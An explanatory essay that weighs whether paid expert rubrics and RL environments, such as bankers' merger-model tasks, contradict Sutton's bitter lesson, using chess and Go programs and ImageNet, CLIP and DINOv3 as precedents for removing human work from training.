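# Expert human data and training environments: hand-engineering behind AI scaling, or one more input that money buys?

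## What the dispute is about

AI developers train language models partly on material that specialists produce for pay. Lawyers, doctors, programmers and bankers write questions, worked answers and grading criteria, which people in the industry call expert data. Engineers build environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or of a company's shared files. Mathematics and programming came first, but Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found growing demand for ordinary office work such as expense reports, customer records and spreadsheets.

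Observers disagree about what this purchasing shows. Many researchers explain AI progress by growth in computing power. The best-known version of this view is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that methods built on human knowledge of a domain eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. Heavy spending on human knowledge of banking or law seems at odds with that. Whether it is depends on what the experts provide and how it is used in training, so it helps to start with a single assignment.

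### From a banker's desk to a model's weights

Handshake AI, a company that recruits professionals to make data for AI developers, has published a set of 100 investment-banking tasks. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes how 172 bankers made them. One task is to build a merger model in Excel. The AI is given the role of an analyst at a large bank whose boss wants to pitch Raytheon on buying General Dynamics. The prompt sets the terms: a 20% premium over General Dynamics' share price, with 60% of the purchase price in new Raytheon shares and the rest in cash, most of it borrowed. The workbook has to show whether the deal would raise or lower Raytheon's earnings per share. It also needs a five-by-five table showing how the result changes with the terms, and three drop-down menus that switch the tax structure, the treatment of General Dynamics' debt and the accounting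 basis.

Whoever writes a task also has to complete it. In the banker's finished workbook for this one, earnings per share rise 14.5%, from $4.85 to $5.56. The task writer then reviews an AI agent's attempt at the same prompt and, with both versions at hand, writes the rubric, which for the merger model has 167 weighted criteria. The balance sheet must balance, total sources of money must equal total uses at $122,625.8 million, give or take $6,130 million, and calculated figures must be live formulas, not typed-in numbers. These three criteria each have a weight of 10, the highest, while less important ones have a weight of 5, 3 or 1.

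A second banker reviews everything and sends it back until both are satisfied, and two more must accept the result. Early committees struggled to agree, and their rubrics differed for similar tasks, so Handshake gave the writers draft criteria from a language model and templates in which they filled in the key values. The bankers worked over 5,700 hours in all, or about 57 per published task, including time spent on review, grading and presumably the drafts that reviewers rejected.

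The grader is a second AI agent. It opens the submitted files, inspects cells and formulas, and passes or fails each criterion. The score is the weighted share of passes,

$$\text{Score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $p_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 54 on the merger model. Its headline answer, a gain of 15.2%, was close to the banker's, and a grader that checked only that figure might well have passed it. It lost marks inside the workbook: the balance sheet was out by $1.8 billion because the agent had left out minority interest (outside owners' stakes in subsidiaries), and Raytheon's net income was a typed-in number.

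The grader agreed with the bankers' consensus on 88.2% of 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, which is good given that two individual bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. But it tends to err toward passing work. It gave a pass in about 19% of the cases that the bankers' consensus failed, and in training every such pass rewards bad work.

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside its neural network that determine its output. Lau and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen 3, an openly released model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 80 tasks and kept another 20, chosen at random, for testing. For each training task, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts. The grader scores each one, and the training algorithm compares the scores. Suppose three attempts at the merger-model task score 5, 10 and 30. The average is 15, so the algorithm adjusts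 the weights to make the steps of the third attempt more likely and those of the other two less likely, and then the model tries again.

On the 20 test tasks, where a perfect score is 1, the smaller model (4 billion weights) rose from 0.01 to 0.13 and the larger (32 billion) from 0.03 to 0.12. Both still scored far below GPT-5.4. The trained models also used their tools more often, so part of the gain may come from learning to open the files and submit something, rather than from learning finance. Lau and colleagues say that nobody should train on this set, because they released it as a test.

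Developers run the same kind of process in private. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had more than 100 former bankers on a project called Mercury. They earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build one Excel financial model a week. They fixed any problems a reviewer raised before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

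### The vocabulary of training

Qwen 3 could attempt a merger model at all because of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text that nobody wrote for that purpose. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Jefferson was President after". A model that has learned some history will predict the next word better than one that has learned only spelling. Post-training is everything that comes later and shapes what the model does, such as Handshake's run on its 80 tasks. That run used reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts and the algorithm makes better-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI trained o1 (2024) this way on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

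An RL environment is the setting in which a model acts. It includes the actions the model can take, the software and files it works with, and how they respond. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb's website on which a model can click and type. A task is one assignment inside an environment and consists of a prompt and a grader. One task on the copied website might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates. A single copy can hold hundreds of tasks.

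A grader, or verifier, scores the attempt. It can be the project's own test suite for a software bug, or a finished file to compare against for a spreadsheet. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 5,928 training tasks that an AI agent had collected, each with an instruction, at least one starting spreadsheet and the correct final one.

Rubrics are used to grade work where no single file is the right answer. Handshake's bankers wrote a separate rubric for every task, which is costly. For *MBABench-2.0* (2026), another test of financial spreadsheets, finance experts wrote a single list of 129 criteria. Of these, 93 apply to every task. Accuracy carries only 19% of the total weight, and the rest goes to qualities such as standard formatting, ease of maintenance and formulas that a colleague can follow.

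A demonstration is a worked answer or sequence of actions that the model learns to imitate. The banker's own merger workbook and the steps that led to it could serve as one, though Lau and colleagues did not use them that way. Demonstrations are practical when a good example is easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build. RL, by contrast, requires attempts at the same task to earn different scores. If every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, comparing them gives the model no training signal, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. Partial credit makes this requirement easier to meet. A small model may never produce an acceptable merger workbook, but some of its failures will meet more of the 167 criteria than others.

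### Sutton's essay

The dispute goes back to Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which claims that one pattern has repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers try to build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. In the long run, this approach levels off and even gets in the way of further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation.

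Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a typical example, a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used statistical models, which relied less on such knowledge and more on computation.

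Sutton's explanation is economic. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers mostly work as if their supply were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Sutton says that knowledge and computation need not conflict but tend to in practice, because working on one takes time from the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

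He names two general methods that seem to scale without limit. One is search, in which a program works through large numbers of possibilities, as a chess program does with future positions. The other is learning, in which a system adjusts itself using data or games against itself. He thinks developers should not build in simple accounts of the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Because the world's complexity is endless, he argues, they should build in only the methods that can find and capture it. He wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

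Sutton says that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so a gain from bankers' rubrics today is what he would predict and does not count against him. He criticizes knowledge that researchers build into the system. In the essay's passage on speech, he puts "huge training sets" on the winning side, without saying who makes them or at what price. A rubric is not code inside the model, but it is a record of what bankers have discovered about good workbooks, and Sutton does not settle whether that makes it built-in knowledge or training data.

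### Two forms of the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI progress comes mainly from larger models, more data and more computation, used with simple methods. In its strong form, computation alone is enough. Sutton comes close to this view when he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". In its weak form, progress needs computation and whatever data that computation requires.

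Other writers use these labels for different claims. For Branwen, the strong version is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, increasingly sophisticated behavior will emerge as they make networks larger. The weak version, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, is that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" for the claim that a model's errors fall along a predictable curve as computation grows, and "strong" for the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as those errors fall. They consider only the weak claim testable.

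Branwen was writing about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which already fits the data-hungry form better than the computation-only one because it learned from a large body of internet text. People "constantly emit large amounts of structured data", as he put it, for their own reasons, and developers collected it. But people write 167 criteria for a hypothetical purchase of General Dynamics only if someone pays them to.

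The weak form of the hypothesis has little content if "whatever data it requires" can cover anything, because then no amount of handwork could count against it. It needs a limit, such as the condition that developers can keep getting more data by spending more money, and that the results extend beyond the particular jobs that people wrote up.

### Two readings of the spending

On the hand-engineering reading, this spending shows that progress has come to depend on specialists' work in each field. An AI system gets better at building merger models because bankers spelled out what a good one contains, and it will get better at contracts or diagnoses when lawyers and doctors have done the same. This work has to be repeated for each profession because each has its own conventions.

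One view is that expert tasks are an input developers buy more of as their budgets grow, just as they buy more chips. People who hold this view say the training method is the same whether the task is building a financial model of a merger or fixing a software bug, and only the content differs. They expect skills to carry over to work that nobody wrote tasks for, and models to write more and more of the tasks.

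### Three questions for each case

Did people supply the solution, the objective or the setting? In chess, the moves of strong players are a solution and the rule for checkmate is an objective, and a program may need only one of them. Handshake's bankers supplied both, along with many of the files that make up the setting. In the RL run, the model was never given the finished workbook, but some of its content entered the run through criteria such as the $122,625.8 million total, which a banker had already worked out.

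At the rate OpenAI reportedly paid, the average task's 57 hours would cost about $8,500, well above the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the usual price of a task (Handshake's own rates may differ). At that average, the 80 training tasks behind the smaller model's gain of 0.12 would have taken bankers about 4,600 hours. That is a poor return if the gain is limited to banking spreadsheets, but possibly a very good one if it extends to other work.

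*FinEvo* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an early answer, for spreadsheets, to what happens when developers remove or automate the human part. It gave a Qwen model 11 existing financial workbooks and had it make 110 tasks by deleting calculations or planting errors. A fresh copy of the same model attempted each task. If it succeeded, the first copy made the task harder; if it failed, the first copy checked whether the task was fair. A fixed program gave a reward only when all the target cells matched the reference values. After training on 88 of these tasks, the model's success rate on 297 financial tasks from a separate test, SpreadsheetBench 2, rose from 13.13% to 19.19%.

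This was one cycle with one mid-sized model, and the figures are not comparable with Handshake's. Still, a model took over writing the tasks. The business logic came from the existing workbooks, and people set the scoring rule. That rule also covers less than a banker's rubric. It compares cell values, so it cannot reward formatting, ease of maintenance or readable formulas. These and other qualities beyond accuracy make up 81% of the weight in *MBABench-2.0*.

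## Chess and Go: removing human moves but keeping the rules of winning

Chess has a scoring rule that covers every game. A player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape, and a few more rules define a draw. This scoring rule is an objective. Someone who knows it can tell who won but may have no idea how to play well. Advice on playing well, such as castling early or valuing a bishop at about three pawns, is part of a solution. Over roughly two decades, researchers removed the human solution from chess and Go programs piece by piece, but they always kept the objective, which matters for anyone who expects rubrics to disappear in the same way.

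### Chess knowledge written by hand

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how programs of this type work, with the free program Stockfish as their main example. To judge a position, the program checks a list of features that human experts have picked out, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature $\phi_i$ has a weight $w_i$, which programmers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the program adds up the results:

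$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

A higher total means a better position $s$. The program combines this total with alpha-beta search, which works through moves and replies and skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Programmers add many rules about which lines to search more deeply, and a good number of these make sense only in chess.

Deep Blue also had an opening book, a store of moves that people had prepared for the start of the game, and an extended book that supplied reasonable moves where the first had none. Sutton fairly counts Deep Blue as a victory for search, but people had still decided which positions the search should rate higher. Anyone adapting such a program to another game had to redo much of this work.

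### AlphaGo: human games first

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and many researchers doubted that a program could evaluate Go positions well. AlphaGo, built by the laboratory DeepMind, learned to do so. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training. In the first, a neural network learned from 30 million positions on an internet Go server to predict the human's next move, and it came to be right 57% of the time. The human moves served as demonstrations, which DeepMind didn't have to commission because people had played the games for their own reasons.

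Next, a copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy, now trained to win rather than only to imitate human players, beat the imitation network in over 80% of games.

Finally, a separate network learned to predict the winner from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on human games, but it memorized them, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share a result, so the network needed positions from many more games. The team had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each, which made the two errors almost equal (0.226 and 0.234).

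The finished program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui still used the network trained to imitate human moves to suggest moves for its search, and this network did this better than the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one.

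### Self-play from random moves

In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and improved through self-play, meaning games against itself. The procedure was:

1. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. With random starting weights, both are worthless.
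2. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. It favors moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. How often the search visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually better than $p$ because the search has looked ahead.
3. The program chooses a move using $\pi$, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules determine the result, $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
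4. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, so that $p$ moves toward $\pi$ and $v$ moves toward $z$.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games. Because it guides the search, the search improves too and gives the network better moves to learn from.

Step 4 consists of making this quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast. If the network gave a player a value of 0.2 and that player won, the term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second term penalizes the network for giving a low probability to moves $a$ that the search preferred, and the third discourages large weights. Everything here except $z$ comes from the program's own play, and working out $z$ takes no human judgment.

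Self-play also solves the problem of finding a suitable opponent. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little from the results, much as a model learns nothing from a task on which every rollout fails. A copy of the program is always about as strong as the program, so either side can win. The copy also improves whenever the program does, so the games get harder without anyone designing a curriculum. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and no one had to label a position or check a move.

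To compare self-play with learning from human data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. Grading the two by how often they agreed with professional play would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher. AlphaGo Zero also found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but came to prefer previously unknown variations.

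A larger AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but added human games and handmade features. The match doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features, but it seems to offer no evidence that the human material was still helping.

### Removing more of the game

AlphaGo Zero still relied on a symmetry that Go has and chess lacks. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what a position means, so each position could serve as eight training examples. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, and it applied one method, with almost identical settings, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver and colleagues list what people still supplied. The program used the complete rules to simulate moves and score finished games. The network's design matched the grid of the board, and its inputs encoded details such as castling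 rights. The team also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add to play, and the typical length of a game to decide when to stop one.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate the games. The full nine-hour run took about 45,000 chip-hours for self-play alone. During play, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the difference by using its learned evaluation to direct the search to fewer and better moves.

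DeepMind used the same method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Board games are therefore weak evidence that skill in one domain carries over to another. However, training for a new game took DeepMind about another day of computing, while Handshake would have to pay its bankers again for every new task.

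MuZero plans without the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways AlphaZero's search relied on those rules: to compute the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to tell when a game had ended. MuZero replaced all three with a learned model that predicts the best moves, the likely winner and any points scored. It matched AlphaZero, and the same algorithm set a new record on 57 Atari video games.

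MuZero learned to predict the effects of its moves, but it was still given its goal. When it played a real move, as opposed to one it was considering, a program with the ordinary rules determined which moves were legal and who had won.

| Program | What people supplied | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Evaluation features, most weights, opening books, search rules, rules of chess | Mostly tuning by people | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
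| AlphaGo | Human games, handmade board features, rules of Go | 30 million self-play games for the forecasting network; several months for the version that beat Lee Sedol | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, board symmetries | 3 days, 4.9 million games | Beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Rules, board symmetries | 40 days, 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
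| AlphaZero, chess | Rules, typical move count and game length | 9 hours, 44 million games | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish 8 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | As for chess | 12 hours, 24 million games | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion |
| AlphaZero, Go | As for chess | 34 hours, 21 million games | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero, board games | Legal moves in the current position, results of finished games | 1 million batches of 2,048 positions | Matched AlphaZero |

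### Stockfish kept its search

AlphaZero did not make engineered chess programs obsolete. In August 2020, Stockfish's volunteer developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions from basic inputs. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from millions of positions that had been evaluated by a search of moderate depth. In the first round of training, those evaluations came from the handwritten terms that the network would replace.

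The new version gained about 93 points on chess's Elo rating scale over 60,000 test games, which corresponds to scoring roughly 63% against the handwritten evaluation. It gained these points even though the network cut the number of positions examined per second by about half, as Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Stockfish's developers expected version 12, the first official release with the network, to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11.

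Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, along with years of human work on which lines to skip and which to search more deeply. The network needs only an ordinary processor, so Stockfish could add a learned evaluation without giving up its fast search. Version 14 brought further gains, after Stockfish's developers trained better networks with help from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open project modeled on AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues thought that some of the usual chess techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger too. A learned component can thus replace handwork in one part of a system while handwork elsewhere remains useful.

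### From checkmate to a legal memo

The rule for checkmate takes a few lines and scored all 44 million of AlphaZero's chess games, while the banker's rubric for the Raytheon merger model scores only one task. Some criteria can be reused across tasks, as most of those in *MBABench-2.0* are, but they mainly cover general qualities of good work. Whether a particular contract, diagnosis or valuation is right depends on its details, so someone who understands those details has to write the grader or at least check it.

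The reason is that recognizing success in chess takes far less knowledge than achieving it. A child can verify a checkmate that only a grandmaster could have found. In legal work the two are much closer together. Suppose a tenant wants to leave a ten-year lease early, and a lawyer has to write a criterion for grading an AI model's advice. A first version might be:

- The memo identifies the cheapest lawful way for the tenant to leave.

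This is an objective, but a grader that doesn't know the cheapest way can't apply it. So the lawyer reads the lease, works out an answer and makes the criterion more specific:

- The memo finds that the tenant can leave for three months' rent.

Now a judging model can check it easily. If the lawyer is right, every correct memo will meet it. But the lawyer had to do the task to write it, and it is useless for the next lease. To make grading more reliable still, the lawyer might add the method:

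- The memo recommends giving notice under clause 14 and paying three months' rent.

By this point the criterion contains the lawyer's solution. Suppose the landlord has missed a deadline, and a different clause therefore lets the tenant leave without paying. A model that noticed this would give better advice than the lawyer but lose the point. The second version would also penalize the model, because the lawyer's answer was wrong. Training on either version would make the better advice less likely.

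This suggests a test: a criterion contains some of the expert's solution if an attempt could lose the point despite serving the client better than the expert's own, by a route the expert did not consider. Checkmate passes because the rule counts every way of winning. The requirement that a balance sheet must balance passes too. So does the merger rubric's demand for live formulas, although it looks like a rule about method, because the boss will want to change the assumptions and typed-in numbers would make that harder. The criterion that fixes the total uses of money is less clear. It works if the prompt settles every assumption behind the figure, but it may penalize sound work if a good banker could reasonably have treated General Dynamics' debt or the deal's fees differently.

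The test is harder to apply in law or medicine than in Go, because a person has to judge which attempt is better. When AlphaGo Zero abandoned standard corner sequences, its wins showed that the new ones worked. When a lawyer makes a novel argument, a second lawyer may not be sure whether it is any good.

A legal memo also can't be judged by whether it beats an opponent. Part of self-play can still work without an opponent. Pan and colleagues had a model create spreadsheet tasks for a copy of itself to solve, but they needed reference values to score the attempts.

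AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent for training without demonstrations, but not for training without graders. It could drop human games only because the rules still determined who had won. Similarly, a developer might stop buying worked memos from lawyers and train on scored attempts alone, and the model might even do better. But without the lawyers' rubrics, the developer would need some other way to tell good advice from bad.

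## ImageNet: from paid labels to web captions and unlabeled images

A Go program can use the rules to work out who has won, but no such rule determines whether a photograph shows a whippet or a greyhound. Researchers training image recognition programs therefore had to ask people. In the late 2000s they paid crowds of internet workers to check millions of pictures for a collection called ImageNet, which made possible one of the best-known breakthroughs in AI. About ten years later, other researchers could train strong image models without buying labels. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for anyone who expects developers to stop paying bankers and lawyers for training data, although paid work returned when Meta wanted a model for a more exacting task.

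### How researchers built ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, is a working dog, a dog, a carnivore and a mammal. WordNet has about 80,000 noun concepts, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of them.

To find candidates, the ImageNet team entered each concept's synonyms into several image search engines. Each query returned at most about a thousand pictures, so they added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected more than 10,000 candidates per concept on average. Only about 10% of image search results were accurate at the time, so people had to check the pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people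 do small online jobs for pay, saw a set of candidates with a definition of the concept and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object.

Workers made mistakes and disagreed with each other, more about some concepts than others. The team therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample of images for each concept and used the results to estimate how far to trust later votes. If two workers said yes and none said no, there was a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining images, the system collected votes until this probability passed a threshold, so harder concepts got more votes.

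The 2009 version held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. At 10,000 candidates per category, workers must have looked through about 50 million images to find them. An independent group checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labeled. By August 2014, the collection had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

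Untrained workers could do this because the task was easy. They only had to judge whether a picture fitted the definition in front of them, so they didn't need to know already what a whippet was. But *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) points out that telling a violin from a viola may take detailed knowledge, and that researchers had to train and test workers before they could make such fine distinctions. Handshake faces the same problem with merger models, at much greater expense.

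### The 2012 competition

From 2010, ImageNet's creators ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of the categories. In 2012 they gave entrants 1,281,167 labeled training images and tested their programs on 100,000 others, whose labels they kept secret. A neural network trained by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat all the other entries "by a significant margin", according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

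The size of the labeled set mattered because a large network can memorize a small set, as AlphaGo's forecasting network did with human games. With over a million varied pictures, a network does better by learning what fur and wheels generally look like. PASCAL VOC, an earlier competition, had 20 categories and 21,738 images in 2012. Clean labels also helped. In 2009, Deng and colleagues tested a simple method that labels a picture by finding similar ones, and it was more accurate with the checked images than with the raw search results.

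The workers' labels were also useful beyond the 1,000 categories. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) recall that researchers soon found that training on ImageNet helped networks with many other vision tasks.

Sutton counts computer vision as a win for learning over built-in knowledge. The 2012 network did learn to recognize a whippet without hand-written rules, but people had confirmed the correct label for every image it was trained on.

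### Brooks's reply to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. In one of his examples, a network for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red. Engineers could fix it by building in color constancy, the ability to recognize the same color under different light, or by collecting enough labeled pictures for the network to learn that ability. Brooks thinks the second option builds in just as much knowledge as the first, and he calls counting it as a win for learning "sleight of hand."

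Brooks says the same about the design of the networks. The image networks of the time were convolutional: they applied the same small filters to every part of a picture, so they responded to a dog on the left in much the same way as to one on the right. People chose this design because they knew that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks also complains that these networks need amounts of data and electricity that only very large companies can afford, and he wants researchers to compare the total cost of each approach, including the human ingenuity.

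His argument about labels applies even more clearly to rubrics. A banker who writes the correct total into a merger rubric puts more knowledge into the training data than a worker who confirms that a picture shows a cat. The strength of his argument depends partly on whether image models kept needing such labels, and after 2019 they needed far fewer.

### Learning from captions

Many pictures on the web come with descriptions that people wrote for their own purposes, such as selling a bicycle or showing friends their holiday. In 2016, Joulin and colleagues trained a network to predict the words in a photograph's caption. Captions became a serious alternative to paid labels in 2021, when Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet.

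CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, compares every image with every text, and adjusts both networks so that each image ends up closer to its own caption than to the others. If $x_i$ is the list for image $i$ and $y_i$ the list for its caption, both scaled to length one, training reduces

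$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability it gives the right image for caption $i$. The model also learns the number $\tau$, which controls how sharply it separates close matches from distant ones. If the right caption gets a probability of 0.9, its term adds about 0.1 to the sum, and if it gets 0.1, the term adds 2.3. This method, called contrastive training, uses the other captions in the batch as the wrong answers, so nobody has to write any.

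To test CLIP on ImageNet, the team turned each category name into a short text such as "a photo of a whippet" and had the model choose the text closest to each image. It was right 76.2% of the time without having trained on ImageNet's labeled images, an approach called zero-shot classification. That is about as accurate as ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million of those images.

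Captions are also human work, but people wrote them for their own reasons, just as Go players had their own reasons for playing the games DeepMind used. This makes much larger training runs possible. Siméoni and colleagues mention two successors of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, that trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. That is thousands of times the number of images in ImageNet, and more descriptions than any developer could have paid people to write.

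### Learning from images alone

Meta's DINO models, which first appeared in 2021, also train without captions. Training uses two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. In DINOv3, the 2025 version, the training program cuts two large pieces and eight small ones out of each picture. The teacher receives only the large pieces, and the student receives all ten. For each piece, a network outputs probabilities over roughly 256,000 slots with no names or fixed meaning. Training adjusts the student so that its output for a small piece, such as a dog's ear, matches the teacher's output for a large piece that may show the whole dog.

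Training doesn't adjust the teacher directly. After each step, the program makes the teacher's weights a running average of the student's,

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

with $m$ just below 1. Averaging smooths out the student's fluctuations, so the teacher tends to be slightly better and gives the student something to learn from. As the student improves, so does the teacher.

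The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, so the method forces the outputs in each batch to spread across the slots. It also hides parts of each picture from the student and trains the student to predict the teacher's output for those parts.

This looks a lot like self-play, except that nothing outside the two networks decides what is correct. People instead supplied an objective that assumes two pieces of one photograph belong together. That assumption is sometimes wrong, since one piece may show a dog and another only sky, but it's right often enough to be useful.

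During long training of a model with about 7 billion weights, classification kept improving, but after roughly 200,000 steps the model got worse at dense tasks. These tasks require an answer for each part of an image, such as segmentation, which marks which pixels belong to which object. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a technique called Gram anchoring. It measures how similar each patch of an image is to every other patch and pulls these similarities back toward those of an earlier version of the model. The model's representation of a patch can still change as long as the similarities stay about the same.

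DINOv3 roughly matches models trained on captions at recognizing what a whole picture shows, and it is clearly better at dense tasks. One likely reason is that captions rarely describe where an object's edge runs. Siméoni and colleagues also discuss Fan and colleagues' 2025 DINO model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained without curated data. It did well on whole pictures but poorly on dense tasks. Captions still have the clear advantage of supplying names. A DINO model may group all whippets together but can't label them as whippets until someone gives it labeled examples or connects it to text, as Meta did with DINOv3 in a later training step.

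Researchers are still changing the method, and Gram anchoring may turn out to be a temporary fix. On a small model, the different training objective in *CODI* (2026) beat Gram anchoring at segmentation by 1.2 points when training continued from an existing model and by 2.9 points when it started from scratch. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that Gram anchoring's effects depend on model size and on which earlier model serves as the reference.

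### The work that remained

Meta began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which the platform's moderators and filters had already screened. A program sorted them into groups of similar pictures and sampled evenly from the groups, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. This left 1,689 million images. Meta added pictures that resembled those in datasets its researchers had chosen, along with some public datasets, including ImageNet itself. To see what this selection achieved, the team trained the same model for 200,000 steps on different collections:

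| Training images | ImageNet categories | Plant and animal species (iNaturalist) | Finding pictures of the same Paris landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected Instagram pool | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Sampled evenly from groups | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Chosen for similarity to selected datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mix | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selecting images made little difference for ImageNet's everyday objects but a large one for species and landmarks. Most of that gain came even when a program balanced the images without a particular dataset to imitate. People designed the program but didn't have to look at the pictures. It also relied on the previous model, DINOv2, to identify similar pictures.

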